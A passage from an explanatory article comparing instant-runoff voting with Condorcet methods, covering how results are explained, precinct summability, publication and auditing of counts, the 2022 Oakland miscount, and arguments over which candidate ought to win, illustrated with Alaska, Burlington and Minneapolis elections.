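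Each rule can also be awkward to explain to supporters of a losing candidate. Under a Condorcet method, Peltola's voters could ask why she lost to Begich, who had 21,977 fewer first choices. Officials could answer that Palin's voters preferred Begich to Peltola by 34,078 to 3,659, which more than made up the gap. Dennis thinks the public would not accept that explanation. He calls it a "political non-starter" that a Condorcet method can elect someone who would finish last in a plurality election, as Begich would have. Condorcet.ca gives a more extreme invented example, in which the Condorcet winner is the first choice of only 6% of voters.

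Under IRV, Begich's voters could ask why he lost to Peltola when more voters preferred him to her. The only true answer is that the count never compared the two head to head. Officials can defend the elimination rule, but Peltola led Begich only in first choices, which don't show which of the two Palin's voters preferred.

Dennis is probably right that many people would at first find Begich's victory the stranger of the two. But that is because Americans are used to counting first choices under plurality voting, not because the explanation is hard to follow.

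IRV becomes the easier rule to explain when there is a cycle. In the 2021 Minneapolis council race, the IRV explanation is still short: Gordon was eliminated, and Worlobah then beat Arab. If minimax by margins had elected Arab instead, Worlobah's supporters could have objected that their candidate beat Arab one on one, which is the kind of comparison the Condorcet principle is based on.

### Proofs about explanations

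Computer scientists have studied how to explain election results, partly because automated systems also combine rankings. They start from the view that a record of the count lets voters check the arithmetic but gives them little reason to think the outcome is good. In *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, Boixel and Endriss (2020) propose an algorithm that starts from a list of principles, called axioms, and searches for a chain of steps leading from them to the outcome.

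Peters, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Explainable Voting* (2020), ask how long such chains must be. They concentrate on the points-based Borda count. Building on earlier work by Cailloux and Endriss, they give a small example with three voters:

1. One voter ranks A, B, C. Since everyone in this group of one puts A first, A should win.
2. Two other voters rank A, B, C and C, B, A. Their rankings are exact opposites, so all three candidates should tie.
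3. If two groups of voters have a winner in common, that candidate should win when the groups combine. A is the only candidate who wins in both groups, so A should win among all three voters.

The principle in the last step is called reinforcement. Peters and colleagues prove that such chains can explain any Borda result in a number of steps that grows no faster than *m*², where *m* is the number of candidates. They also prove that, for nearly every large set of random rankings, any explanation built from their principles needs at least on the order of *m*² steps. Plurality voting and approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, need only about *m* steps. An explanation of the Borda result for Burlington's 2009 mayoral ballots is barely longer than one for eight voters, because length depends on the number of candidates, not the number of voters.

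These theorems favor neither IRV nor Condorcet methods. Both rules violate reinforcement, so the proofs for Borda do not carry over to them. One example with nine voters shows this for both:

| | Rankings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 voters: A, B, C; 1 voter: B, A, C | A wins under either rule |
| Group 2 | 2 voters each: A, C, B; C, B, A; B, A, C | A perfectly symmetrical three-way tie |
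| Together | All nine voters | B wins under either rule |

Reinforcement requires A to win among all nine voters. But B beats both A and C by 5 to 4, so every Condorcet method elects B. IRV also elects B. A has 4 first choices, B has 3 and C has 2, so C is eliminated and both of C's ballots go to B, who beats A by 5 to 4.

Boixel and Endriss's approach is more flexible because the user chooses the principles. If the list includes the principle that a candidate who beats every rival should win, the case for Begich in Alaska takes a single step. The argument is that short only for people who already accept the principle, which supporters of the two methods dispute. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025) make a similar objection to this whole line of research in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*. They argue that good reasons can support several outcomes, so showing that a result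 is justified does not explain how the rule reached it.

Contet and colleagues instead look for the smallest set of head-to-head preferences that guarantees the winner, whatever the rest of the pairwise table contains. They call a set that guarantees the winner a minimal support if removing any preference from it would break the guarantee. In one example with five voters and four candidates, the minimax winner beats each of its three rivals. For each rival, it is enough to show that three voters prefer the winner, which takes nine of the 30 preferences in the table. Another minimal support for the same winner needs 13.

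In general, with *n* voters, the smallest support under minimax has between about *n*/2 and *n* preferences for each of the *m* − 1 rivals. The lower figure is a bare majority against every rival, which confirms the one-sentence Condorcet explanation that the winner's own head-to-head victories are enough to establish the win. The result can't show that Condorcet results are easier to explain than IRV results, because Contet and colleagues study only rules that work from the pairwise table, which doesn't contain enough information to run an IRV count.

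They also concede that rules of this kind will probably stay confined to small, low-stakes elections until somebody makes them more transparent and accessible. They report some evidence that explanations would help, from an experiment in which Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus compared explanations by members of the public with explanations that an algorithm generated from features of the votes. Both kinds did about equally well, and explanations made people who disliked the result more willing to accept the winner. The experiment did not compare IRV with a Condorcet method.

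### A ballot that asks about each pair

Foley and Maskin propose a ballot without rankings. An open primary would send three candidates to the general election, where voters would choose between the candidates in each pair. They illustrate this with the 2022 Senate race in Ohio, adding the moderate Republican Rob Portman to the two actual nominees, the Democrat Tim Ryan and the Republican JD Vance. Voters would choose between Ryan and Portman, between Ryan and Vance, and between Portman and Vance.

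This ballot makes the Condorcet rule almost self-explanatory. Each contest looks like an ordinary two-candidate election, and a candidate who wins both of their contests wins the office. Foley and Maskin also hope the ballot would break what they call voters' obsession with first choices, since voters wouldn't mark one. They expect election-night results to be easier to follow because nobody would have to derive the head-to-head totals from rankings.

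The ballot is simple only when there are few candidates. Three candidates require three questions but five would require ten, so the ballot depends on a primary that cuts the field. Voters can also give circular answers, such as Ryan over Portman, Portman over Vance and Vance over Ryan, which a ranked ballot rules out. Two of the eight possible sets of answers to the three questions are circular. If the whole electorate produced a cycle, a rule that resolved it using first choices would require officials to work out each voter's ranking from the three answers, which would be impossible for voters whose answers were circular.

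Making three marks to fill one office might also confuse voters. Participants in the Center for Civic Design's sessions expected to make as many marks as there were winners, and were confused when the numbers differed. Foley and Maskin also leave open whether voters would prefer the pairwise ballot or a ranked one, which would be easy to test in an experiment.

### Confusion in repeal campaigns and bans

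*Voter Satisfaction with Ranked-Choice Voting* (2025), a Duke University study, notes that political groups opposed to IRV have called ranked ballots so hard to understand that they burden the right to vote. Courts have dismissed that challenge, but the claim remains prominent in campaigns against IRV.

Alaska provides the best record of how voters respond. Voters there kept the state's system by only 743 votes in 2024 and voted on it again in November 2026. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026), a FairVote article, puts the result at 54% to 46% with all votes counted. That is the widest margin of the three statewide votes on the system, including its adoption in 2020.

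The result suggests that complaints about confusion did not persuade more Alaskans as they gained experience with the system. But some people may have voted on other parts of the measure, which, according to Percival, would also have restored party primaries and repealed campaign-finance rules. A simpler description of the count also would not answer every complaint. ABC News reported in October 2026 that President Trump had called the system a "Democrat scam" and suggested, without evidence, that it was a way to cheat.

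Opponents have had more success elsewhere. ABC News counts 19 states that ban RCV. Legislatures passed 18 of the bans, including Florida's and Ohio's, between 2022 and 2026, and Missouri's voters approved the other in a statewide vote in 2024. The bans are therefore mostly evidence about what legislators think.

Switching to a Condorcet count would not remove most of this opposition, because critics object largely to the ranked ballot, which both rules use. Marquette's Condorcet count also drew complaints about difficulty. Whether a ban would cover a Condorcet method depends on its wording. A statute that forbids ranking candidates would rule out both counts but might allow Foley and Maskin's pairwise ballot. A statute that forbids counting by successive elimination would leave most Condorcet methods legal but probably ban bottom-two runoff.

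## Which count is easier to report and check?

Supporters of Condorcet methods call their count more transparent than instant-runoff voting (IRV), partly because each polling place can publish its own pairwise table on election night and anyone can add the tables up. IRV usually requires officials to bring the ballots, or electronic records of them, together first. However, IRV has working software, court rulings in its favor and an easier hand count.

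### Totals that add up

Bristow-Johnson (2023), in *Precinct Summability*, calls a voting method precinct-summable if anyone can find the winner by adding up totals that each polling place publishes when the polls close. Plurality voting has this property. Pairwise tables can also be added up this way, because the number of voters who prefer A to B in a city is the sum of the numbers in its precincts.

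IRV rounds do not add up in this way, because different precincts can eliminate different candidates. Suppose two precincts of 100 voters each vote as follows:

| Ranking | Precinct 1 | Precinct 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 31 | 31 | 62 |
| B, A, C | 42 | 27 | 69 |
| C, A, B | 27 | 42 | 69 |

An instant-runoff count of Precinct 1 alone eliminates C, and A then beats B 58 to 42. A count of Precinct 2 alone eliminates B, and A beats C 58 to 42. When officials combine the ballots, A has the fewest first choices and is eliminated, and B beats C 131 to 69, so A loses the election despite winning both precincts. Pairwise totals avoid this problem because they can be added across precincts. A beats B 58 to 42 in Precinct 1 and 73 to 27 in Precinct 2, which makes 131 to 69 overall, and A beats C by the same total.

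For IRV to be summable, each polling place would have to publish a total for every candidate in every possible set of remaining candidates. Each of *m* candidates belongs to 2^(*m* − 1) such sets, so this takes *m* × 2^(*m* − 1) numbers, or 80 for five candidates. A pairwise table takes *m*(*m* − 1), or 20. Bristow-Johnson's figure for IRV is 205 because he counts every different ranking a voter could mark.

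| Candidates | Pairwise table | IRV, by set of survivors | IRV, by ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 32 | 40 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 205 |
| 6 | 30 | 192 | 1,236 |
| 10 | 90 | 5,120 | 6,235,300 |

The third column includes sets with only one survivor, which don't affect the result. Without them, a three-candidate race needs only nine numbers, the three first-choice totals and the six entries of the pairwise table. These are enough to apply both rules, because the first choices show whom IRV eliminates and the pairwise table contains the final-round totals. In Alaska's special election of August 2022, each polling place could have published its nine numbers, and the sums would have shown that Peltola won under IRV and that Begich beat each rival head to head.

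Summable IRV totals for four candidates require 28 numbers, so Alaska, whose primary sends four candidates to the general election, could publish them. The objection that IRV is not summable is therefore weak for small fields, but it is strong for a contest like New York's eleven-candidate mayoral primary, where the IRV totals would require more than 11,000 numbers, compared with 110 for a pairwise table.

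Condorcet methods also differ in the counts they need. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method need only the pairwise table. Bottom-two runoff uses IRV's round totals to decide which two candidates to compare, and a law that falls back on IRV needs those totals too. In both cases, the pairwise table is enough when one candidate beats every rival, but officials would have to return to the ballots to resolve a cycle among many candidates.

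### What election offices publish, and when

Alaska publishes a lot of data before it runs the official rounds, which appear 15 days after the election. The Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Results* (2026) offers first-choice totals by precinct and a downloadable cast vote record of voters' rankings, which leaves out ballots that officials counted only by hand. The division also runs the IRV count separately for each precinct, but labels these results informational because, as in the example above, they do not affect the overall result.

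The Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office's *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Highlights Final Day of Election Ballot Counting* (2024) explains that state law sets the 15-day period so that officials can include all absentee, early and questioned ballots. The wait therefore has little to do with IRV, and late ballots would delay a final pairwise table just as long.

In Alaska's November 2026 election, outsiders could count the ranked-choice rounds before the official count. Huang (2026), in *Preliminary ranked choice voting results in Alaska’s 2026 elections*, published unofficial rounds the day after the election, using a record of about 203,000 ballots. Stone (2026), in *Where does ranked choice voting leave Peltola and other candidates?*, published a newsroom's own count the day before the official one. Huang reports that FairVote's unofficial counts nearly matched the official rounds.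 Early counts can still mislead. A count of the first ballot file put Senator Dan Sullivan ahead of Mary Peltola by 51% to 49%, although she was leading in the fuller first-choice totals and went on to win.

Publishing whole ballots could let someone who buys or coerces votes check that voters complied, a risk that publishing totals mostly avoids. With ten candidates there are millions of possible rankings, so they could demand an unusual ordering of the minor candidates and then look for it in the file.

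Maine has to bring ballots and memory sticks to Augusta before it can run a ranked-choice count. *Inside the 17-hour final day of Maine’s ranked-choice voting count* (PenBay Pilot, 2026) describes this process in the June 2026 primary. Law enforcement officers collected voting materials from around the state. Cities and towns with scanners sent encrypted memory sticks, and towns that count by hand sent their paper ballots for scanning. Staff began entering results three days after the election and finished on the tenth day, after a printer jam, mixed-up memory sticks and a livestream that failed just before the expected announcement. The public could watch in person or online. Supporters saw the episode as proof of openness, while critics saw it as proof that the system is unworkable. In *Maine’s ranked-choice count faces debates over speed and communication* (Kail, 2026), staff from several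 campaigns said faster results or clearer communication would improve public trust.

With summable totals, each town in Maine could have reported its own table, which could have avoided much of the transport. But towns that count by hand would have had more work, and scanners would have needed software that produces pairwise totals.

Maine sometimes has to run the ranked-choice rounds even when they are very unlikely to change the winner. Hutchinson (2026), in *Ranked choice voting confirms LePage win in Maine 2nd District*, reports that Paul LePage led Matt Dunlap by 170,263 to 164,845 in November 2026. LePage had 50.8% of the ballots that ranked a declared candidate first but only 49.9% of all ballots cast, and Maine law requires a majority of all ballots cast. Dunlap needed a net gain of more than 5,418 votes from the other 6,140 ballots, most of which had no valid first choice, and he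 had already conceded. The state still ran the rounds, nine days after the election, and LePage won by 5,458.

New York City released the round-by-round results of its June 2025 primary a week after election day. In its first such release, in 2021, the Board of Elections included about 135,000 test ballots. It withdrew the results within hours, after Eric Adams's campaign pointed out that the vote total had jumped since election night. The error was easy to spot because first-choice totals can be added up and the board had already published them.

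### Rounds and pairs side by side

Burlington's 2009 election for mayor shows what a citizen can learn from each kind of table. These are the IRV rounds, without the minor candidates:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 2,951 | 3,294 | 4,061 |
| Kiss | 2,585 | 2,981 | 4,313 |
| Montroll | 2,063 | 2,554 | out |
| Smith | 1,306 | out | – |

And this is the pairwise table, from the tallies that Bristow-Johnson compiled:

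| | over Montroll | over Kiss | over Wright | over Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Montroll** | – | 4,064 | 4,597 | 4,570 |
| **Kiss** | 3,476 | – | 4,313 | 3,944 |
| **Wright** | 3,664 | 4,061 | – | 3,971 |
| **Smith** | 2,997 | 3,576 | 3,793 | – |

A table of instant-runoff rounds is easier to read without explanation than a pairwise table. In the first, a reader goes from left to right, sees who drops out and finds the winner in the last column. In a pairwise table, the reader has to compare each number with its mirror image across the diagonal. The online voting service CIVS makes this easier by coloring the cells so that readers can see at a glance whether there is a cycle.

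The pairwise table shows more of what voters marked than the round totals do. It gives a complete order of Montroll, Kiss, Wright and Smith, while the rounds give only one of these comparisons, Kiss against Wright. But readers can't tell from the pairwise table that Wright had the most first choices, or work out the IRV result. An office that holds the ballot records can publish both tables at almost no extra cost, whichever rule decides the winner.

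### The wrong winner in Oakland

A software setting caused the most serious counting error in American IRV elections, in Oakland's 2022 school board race. Alameda County certified the results on December 8, according to Oakland North's *‘Guess what I just found out — I won the election’* (2023), and Nick Resnick took office the next day. On December 28 the county announced that it had counted the ballots incorrectly and that the error affected this race's outcome. It did not name the winner, but Mike Hutchinson announced on Facebook the same day that he had won.

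Some voters leave the first column of a ranked ballot blank and mark a candidate in the second. Oakland's rules move such a candidate up to first place. The Alameda County Registrar of Voters' *Ranked-Choice Voting Tally* explains that the software instead suspended these ballots, 235 of them in this race. McCune found that the error also affected ballots with a write-in candidate first, and compares the totals after the write-ins were out:

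| | Certified count | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| Resnick | 9,954 | 10,015 |
| Manigo | 8,153 | 8,190 |
| Hutchinson | 8,112 | 8,227 |

In the certified count, Hutchinson trailed Pecolia Manigo by 41 votes and was eliminated, and Resnick then beat Manigo. In the corrected count, Manigo trailed Hutchinson by 37 votes and was eliminated, and Hutchinson then beat Resnick by 256. Fewer than 1% of ballots had changed the order of elimination and therefore the winner.

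Ballotpedia (2023) credits two outside groups that support IRV, FairVote and the California Ranked Choice Voting Coalition, with finding the mistake. They ran their own count from the ballot records, and KTVU's *Election error in Alameda County names new winner in District 4 race* reports that FairVote noticed its results did not match the county's. A post on Election Law Blog says that the registrar confirmed the error within a week of hearing about it, but that earlier access to the records would have been ideal. Resnick resigned, and according to Ballotpedia's *Nick Resnick*, a judge declared Hutchinson the winner on March 6, 2023.

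This error was corrected only because the county released whole ballots. Summable totals might not have helped, since polling places using the same wrong setting could have published totals with the same ballots missing. The case weakens the claim that summability alone makes a count trustworthy. It also weakens the claim that IRV can't be transparent, because anyone with the ballot file and some programming skill could repeat the count.

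Oakland also shows how IRV can magnify a small mistake. Leaving out the suspended ballots would not have reversed any of the head-to-head results. Hutchinson's lead over Resnick and Resnick's 599-vote lead over Manigo were both larger than the 235 missing ballots. Manigo led Hutchinson by 48 votes, and the missing ballots favored Hutchinson, so leaving them out would only have widened Manigo's lead. The IRV outcome, however, depended on a narrow gap between second and third place. A Condorcet count is just as vulnerable to small errors when one of the winner's matchups is close.

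Under either method, the law has to specify how to count ballots that skip a rank or give two candidates the same rank. In a 2021 city council race in Portland, Maine, the software reported a final-round tie, with 8,529 votes each for Brandon Mazer and Roberto Rodriguez. A hand recount put Rodriguez ahead by a handful of votes, and Mazer dropped his legal challenge. McCune calculates that Mazer would have won the software count 8,552 to 8,539 if Portland had used Minneapolis's rule for ballots with two candidates in the same rank.

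### Auditing the paper ballots

A risk-limiting audit compares a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result, because checking a file of ballot records doesn't show that the file matches the paper. Officials keep sampling until the evidence for the reported result is strong enough, and if it never is, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that a wrong outcome will survive the audit. With a limit of 5%, an audit would have had at least a 95% chance of correcting Oakland's result, whatever caused the error.

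A Condorcet winner is statistically simple to audit. With *m* candidates, auditors need to confirm that the winner beats each of the *m* − 1 rivals. An IRV audit has to rule out every order of elimination that would have produced a different winner. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, developed the first practical way to do this. Their program uses the ballot records to find a set of simple statements, such as "Hutchinson stays ahead of Manigo when only three remain", that together rule out every other winner. They found that checking a small fraction of the ballots would be enough in almost all the real elections they tested, if the original count was accurate.

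RAIRE needs electronic ballot records, which don't exist where officials count by hand. *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (Ek, Stark and colleagues, 2023) introduced AWAIRE, which works without those records by using the sampled ballots to choose which statements to test. *Improving the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive Audits of IRV Elections* (2024) reported that RAIRE and AWAIRE were then the only two methods for risk-limiting audits of IRV.

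In 2023, Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections*, compared the two rules on the same ballots. They took real IRV elections from New South Wales and the United States, all with a Condorcet winner, and estimated how many paper ballots auditors would need to compare with the electronic records at a 5% risk limit. These are some of the estimates:

| Contest | IRV audit | Condorcet audit |
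|---|---|---|
| Lismore, New South Wales, 2015 | 1,138 | 4,689 |
| Lismore, New South Wales, 2019 | 1,363 | 313 |
| Gosford, New South Wales, 2015 | 3,889 | 3,889 |
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | 624 | 624 |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | 499 | 499 |
| Aspen mayor, 2009 | 100 | 142 |
| San Francisco mayor, 2007 | 10 | 9 |

In most contests the two audits need the same or nearly the same sample size, because the closest matchup is the final one, which both must check. Lismore is the exception. The Condorcet audit was harder there in 2015, and the IRV audit was harder in 2019. In 2015, when the National Party candidate won, the hardest result for the IRV audit to confirm was that Labor had finished 414 votes behind the Greens with three candidates left. The Condorcet audit had to confirm that the National candidate would have beaten Labor head to head, by 186 votes. In 2019, when Labor won, the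 IRV audit had to confirm that Labor had survived the three-candidate round by 360 votes, while Labor's closest head-to-head win was by 1,150.

Contests with a cycle are harder to audit under either rule. Blom and colleagues also tested nine sets of ballots without a Condorcet winner, including several council elections that originally filled more than one seat. RAIRE found no usable audit for seven of them, in six cases because it had not finished after 24 hours. Sampling worked in six of the nine for ranked pairs and in only two for minimax. Schulze's method does not fit their auditing framework. Any Condorcet method can still use the simple audit whenever one candidate beats every rival, so a city would need a full hand count only in the rare contest with a cycle.

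### The practical case for IRV

Election offices have reason to prefer IRV partly because of their equipment. American officials generally have to use software that state or federal authorities have approved, and approved systems can already run an IRV count. Alaska's guide to its software settings mentions IRV, the single transferable vote and a points-based variant, but no Condorcet method. A programmer could add a pairwise count in an afternoon, since the ballot records already hold the rankings, but testing and approval would take longer.

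Approved software still has to be set up correctly. The same guide lists an option called "Use First Round Suspension", which Alaska does not use. Alameda County mistakenly suspended ballots with a blank first choice. A pairwise count has no rounds, so it needs no settings for them.

Courts have also upheld IRV. Minnesota's supreme court allowed Minneapolis to use it in 2009, and a federal appeals court upheld San Francisco's version in 2011. There is no comparable ruling for a Condorcet count, because governments have hardly ever used one. Bristow-Johnson finds support for Condorcet in a 1911 opinion by a North Dakota judge, who criticized Bucklin voting, another ranked system, for counting marks on ballots when an election is meant to count persons. A head-to-head majority does count persons, but the opinion was not about Condorcet methods, so the first city to adopt one should still expect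 to defend it in court.

IRV's clearest practical advantage is that it is easier to count by hand. *Efficient Weighting Schemes for Auditing Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2024) notes that officials tabulate many IRV elections by hand. They sort the ballots into piles by first choice, then re-sort only the smallest pile in each round. When *k* candidates remain, the smallest pile holds at most 1/*k* of the remaining ballots, so with five candidates, counters handle each ballot fewer than 1.8 times on average (1 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3). A full pairwise table for five candidates takes ten comparisons per ballot, and confirming an already known winner takes four.

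Polling places can do all their Condorcet counting at once, whereas IRV counters must wait after each round to learn who is eliminated. This saves time but not labor, which grows quickly with the number of candidates. With only three candidates, there is little difference between the methods. Counters can sort the ballots once into nine piles, one for each possible ranking, and add up the piles to get both results.

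## Is the Condorcet winner the candidate who ought to win?

In Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in August 2022, instant-runoff voting (IRV) failed to elect a candidate who would have beaten every rival head to head. Whether those results were mistakes depends on what an election is for. Supporters of Condorcet methods hold that if more voters prefer one candidate to another, the second should not win. Supporters of IRV give more weight to first choices and to the groups of voters behind them. Each side also points out, correctly, that the other's rule violates basic mathematical principles.

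### Majority, compromise and independence

Foley and Maskin rest the case for Condorcet on three principles. The first is majority will: 55% of voters prefer Purple to Red, so electing Red overrides them. The second is compromise, since Purple stands between two extremes and is the second choice of everyone who does not rank Purple first. The third is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the choice between Red and Purple to depend only on how voters rank those two, whatever they think of Blue. Their argument from the third principle has four steps:

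1. Suppose the 30% who ranked Blue, Purple, Red had instead ranked Purple, Red, Blue. Everyone now puts Blue last, and Purple has 55% of first choices, so any sensible rule elects Purple.
2. Nobody has changed the order of Red and Purple. If Red should lose to Purple in the changed election, Red should not win the original one.
3. Blue should not win the original either, with 30% of first choices and no second choices.
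4. That leaves Purple.

The appeal to majority will is nearly circular, because it depends on defining "the will of the majority" as majorities between pairs of candidates, which is what a Condorcet count measures. The argument from independence is stronger because it starts from an election whose result nobody would dispute.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, use an easily tested version of independence, under which removing losing candidates from the ballot must not change the winner. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, use a stylized version of the 2016 Republican primaries to show how a runoff fails this test. In their example, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 25% rank Kasich, Rubio, Trump. Kasich is eliminated first, and Rubio then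 beats Trump by 60 to 40. Without Trump on the ballot, Kasich beats Rubio by 65 to 35. A Condorcet winner always passes the test, because a candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head also beats whoever remains.

No rule can guarantee in every election that the winner stays the same when a loser withdraws. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the rule elects A. If B withdraws, C beats A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1951. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore asked which rule satisfies the usual principles for the widest range of electorates. They required that a rule treat all voters alike, treat all candidates alike, never elect someone whom every voter ranks below another candidate on the ballot, ignore the withdrawal of losers, and produce a single winner apart from rare ties. They proved that Condorcet's rule meets all five requirements whenever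 the rankings voters might hold cannot produce a cycle like the one above. Wherever any other rule meets all five, Condorcet's does too, and for every other rule there are electorates where Condorcet's meets all five and that rule does not.

This is the best mathematical argument on the Condorcet side, but real voters do not keep to the permitted rankings. Alaskans cast all six possible orderings of Begich, Palin and Peltola, including some that together could form a cycle. The theorem is also persuasive only to people who accept independence as a requirement, which some of IRV's defenders do not.

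### Core support

Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*, give the most developed reason for rejecting it. The paper comes from IRV's own camp, since two of its authors work for FairVote and a third is Greg Dennis. They describe IRV as a set of head-to-head contests in which some voters may not take part. To compare two candidates, start from the order in which IRV ranks the whole field. Leave out any voter who prefers to both of them a third candidate, if that third candidate finished ahead of the lower of the two. The remaining voters decide by majority. Hyman and colleagues call this the core support criterion, and call a count of all the ballots broad support. In Alaska the two give these results:

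| Contest | Core support | Broad support |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola v. Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 | 91,266 to 86,026 |
| Peltola v. Begich | 75,799 to 53,810 (without Palin's voters) | 79,451 to 87,859 |
| Palin v. Begich | 58,973 to 53,810 (without Peltola's voters) | 63,618 to 101,217 |

Peltola wins both of her contests on core support, while Begich wins both of his on broad support. Hyman and colleagues prove that IRV is the only rule that satisfies their criterion. Every other candidate finishes ahead of the last-placed one, so each comparison with that candidate counts only the ballots that rank one of the two first. The last-placed candidate must therefore have the fewest first choices, and IRV eliminates that candidate first. The same reasoning applies to the next candidate up.

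The criterion and the rule are equivalent, so the criterion cannot by itself justify the rule. The justification has to come from the reason for leaving voters out. For Hyman and colleagues, that reason is freedom of association, including the freedom not to associate. Just as only a party's own supporters vote in its primary, they argue, Democrats should not choose between two Republicans, and voters who oppose Trump may choose between Begich and Peltola without interference from his supporters.

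A Condorcet supporter can answer that these are two different dividing lines, one between parties and one over Trump, each drawn where it fits the result. Palin's voters also backed a Republican, and most of those who marked a second choice chose Begich. The argument also only partly fits Burlington. IRV arguably kept Republicans out of a choice between a Progressive and a Democrat, but it equally kept Progressives out of the choice between the Democrat and the Republican, who belonged to no common association.

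Hyman and colleagues concede that the ballots alone cannot show when leaving voters out is appropriate, and that one has to know the political context. Their argument is therefore a better defense of one result than of a law, which has to apply to elections whose context nobody yet knows. They also treat marking a second choice as a sign of willingness to support other candidates, and 79% of Begich's voters did so, compared with 64% of Palin's and 69% of Peltola's. But most Palin and Peltola voters also marked a second choice, and IRV never used those choices, which appeared on 89,753 ballots, 48% of all ballots cast.

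### Liked most or disliked least

Slatky objects that a Condorcet winner may only be the candidate whom voters dislike least. If a liberal and a conservative each have 40% to 50% of the vote and a moderate has 10% to 15%, the moderate beats either opponent by being the second choice of everyone else, even if nobody is enthusiastic. Slatky grants that a football team that beats all its opponents is the best team, but football games are one-on-one contests and elections are not. A rule that always chose the moderate would also shut out leaders who set out to move the center, such as Franklin Roosevelt and Ronald Reagan.

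Foley and Maskin offer nearly the same case as a reason to adopt Condorcet voting. For their Ohio example, in which Rob Portman joins the 2022 Senate race, they guess how voters would have ranked the candidates:

| | 38% | 7% | 9% | 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Ryan | Portman | Portman | Vance |
| Second choice | Portman | Ryan | Vance | Portman |
| Third choice | Vance | Vance | Ryan | Ryan |

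Under IRV, Portman is eliminated with 16% and Vance beats Ryan by 55 to 45. Head to head, Portman beats Vance by 54 to 46 and Ryan by 62 to 38 (Foley and Maskin give 60 to 40). Supporters of IRV and of Condorcet methods would agree on these results but disagree about whether Portman deserved the seat.

Part of Slatky's argument is mistaken. The Condorcet winner tends to be the candidate closest to the electorate's middle voter, so a left-leaning city will usually have a left-leaning Condorcet winner. Roosevelt and Reagan both won majorities of the popular vote, so a Condorcet count of that vote would have elected them too. Slatky's better point is that rankings record the order of preferences, not their strength. This is also true of IRV, because a voter's first choice may be as grudging as their second.

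The appeal to compromise doesn't favor Condorcet methods over all others, even for someone who values moderation above everything else. McCune and colleagues found other ranked voting methods whose winners were, on average, more moderate than those of either Condorcet methods or IRV.

### How often IRV elects an unpopular candidate

McCune and Wilson tested IRV against four definitions of the weakest of three candidates: the lowest Borda total, last place under Bucklin voting, the most last-place rankings and, in simulations, the greatest total distance from the voters, which they treat as the lowest social utility. They excluded the Condorcet loser and the candidate with the fewest first choices, neither of whom can win under IRV, ties aside. They ran 100,000 simulations of each kind, each with 4,001 voters and three candidates placed at random. For real elections, they reduced the field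 to three and filled in missing rankings from the pattern on other ballots. The table gives the share of elections in which IRV elected the weakest candidate.

| Elections (complete ballots) | Lowest Borda total | Last under Bucklin | Most last places | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 401 American | 0.25% | 2.24% | 2.74% | – |
| 325 Australian | 0.31% | 3.38% | 5.85% | – |
| Simulated, one central cluster on a line | 1.74% | 0% | 0% | 0.19% |
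| Simulated, two camps on a line | 8.86% | 0% | 0% | 0.69% |
| Simulated, polarized in two dimensions | 12.08% | 2.15% | 8.53% | 2.70% |

The zeros follow from voters ranking candidates by their distance along a line. No voter puts the middle candidate last, so more than half rank the same outer candidate last. That candidate is a Condorcet loser and cannot win under IRV.

In the most polarized simulations, when 35% of voters ranked only one candidate, IRV elected the candidate with the lowest utility 21.2% of the time. The rate at which it elected the candidate with the lowest Borda total fell to 0.3%. Condorcet methods did slightly better than IRV on utility when ballots were complete, and about the same when many were incomplete.

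On the ballots as voters marked them, weak winners were very rare, and only some of them are evidence against IRV in particular. One of the two American cases, the Minneapolis Ward 2 race, had no Condorcet winner. In the Australian district of Lismore in 2015, the IRV winner had the lowest Borda total under one way of scoring blanks, but was also the Condorcet winner. Condorcet methods can also elect a candidate who is weak by another measure, because whenever the two rules disagree in a three-way race, the Condorcet winner has the fewest first choices. McCune and Wilson doubt that voters would often tolerate such a winner.

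### When extra support makes a candidate lose

The claim that Condorcet methods are mathematically sounder relies largely on a defect of IRV called non-monotonicity, in which ranking a candidate higher can make that candidate lose. Graham-Squire and McCune show this with the Alaska ballots. If 6,000 voters who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Peltola would have had 81,787 first choices, Begich 53,810 and Palin 52,974. The count would then have eliminated Palin instead of Begich. Palin's remaining ballots would have given Begich 34,078 votes and Peltola 3,659, and Begich would have beaten Peltola, the actual winner, by 87,888 to 85,446.

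On these figures, Peltola would have lost with 5,165 to 8,441 such converts and won with fewer or more. Among 182 contests, Graham-Squire and McCune found three in which extra support could have made the winner lose (Alaska, Burlington and Minneapolis) and two in which a loser could have won by being ranked lower on some ballots.

Hyman and colleagues accept the defect as a trade-off for core support. IRV counts voters' preferences between two other leading candidates only after their favorite is eliminated. When Palin falls to last place, she is eliminated and her voters' preference for Begich counts.

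Under a Condorcet method, a Condorcet winner cannot lose by gaining support, because moving up some ballots only adds to that candidate's head-to-head totals. Minimax, which elects the candidate with the smallest worst defeat, keeps this protection in a cycle, because moving its winner up can only shrink that candidate's defeats and enlarge those of the others. A Condorcet law that falls back on IRV does not protect its winner in this way. In Minneapolis, if 456 of the voters who ranked Arab first and Worlobah second had swapped the two, the cycle would have remained and the fallback would have eliminated Arab. Worlobah would then have lost to Gordon by 3,708 to 3,635, despite gaining support.

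### When voters do better by staying home

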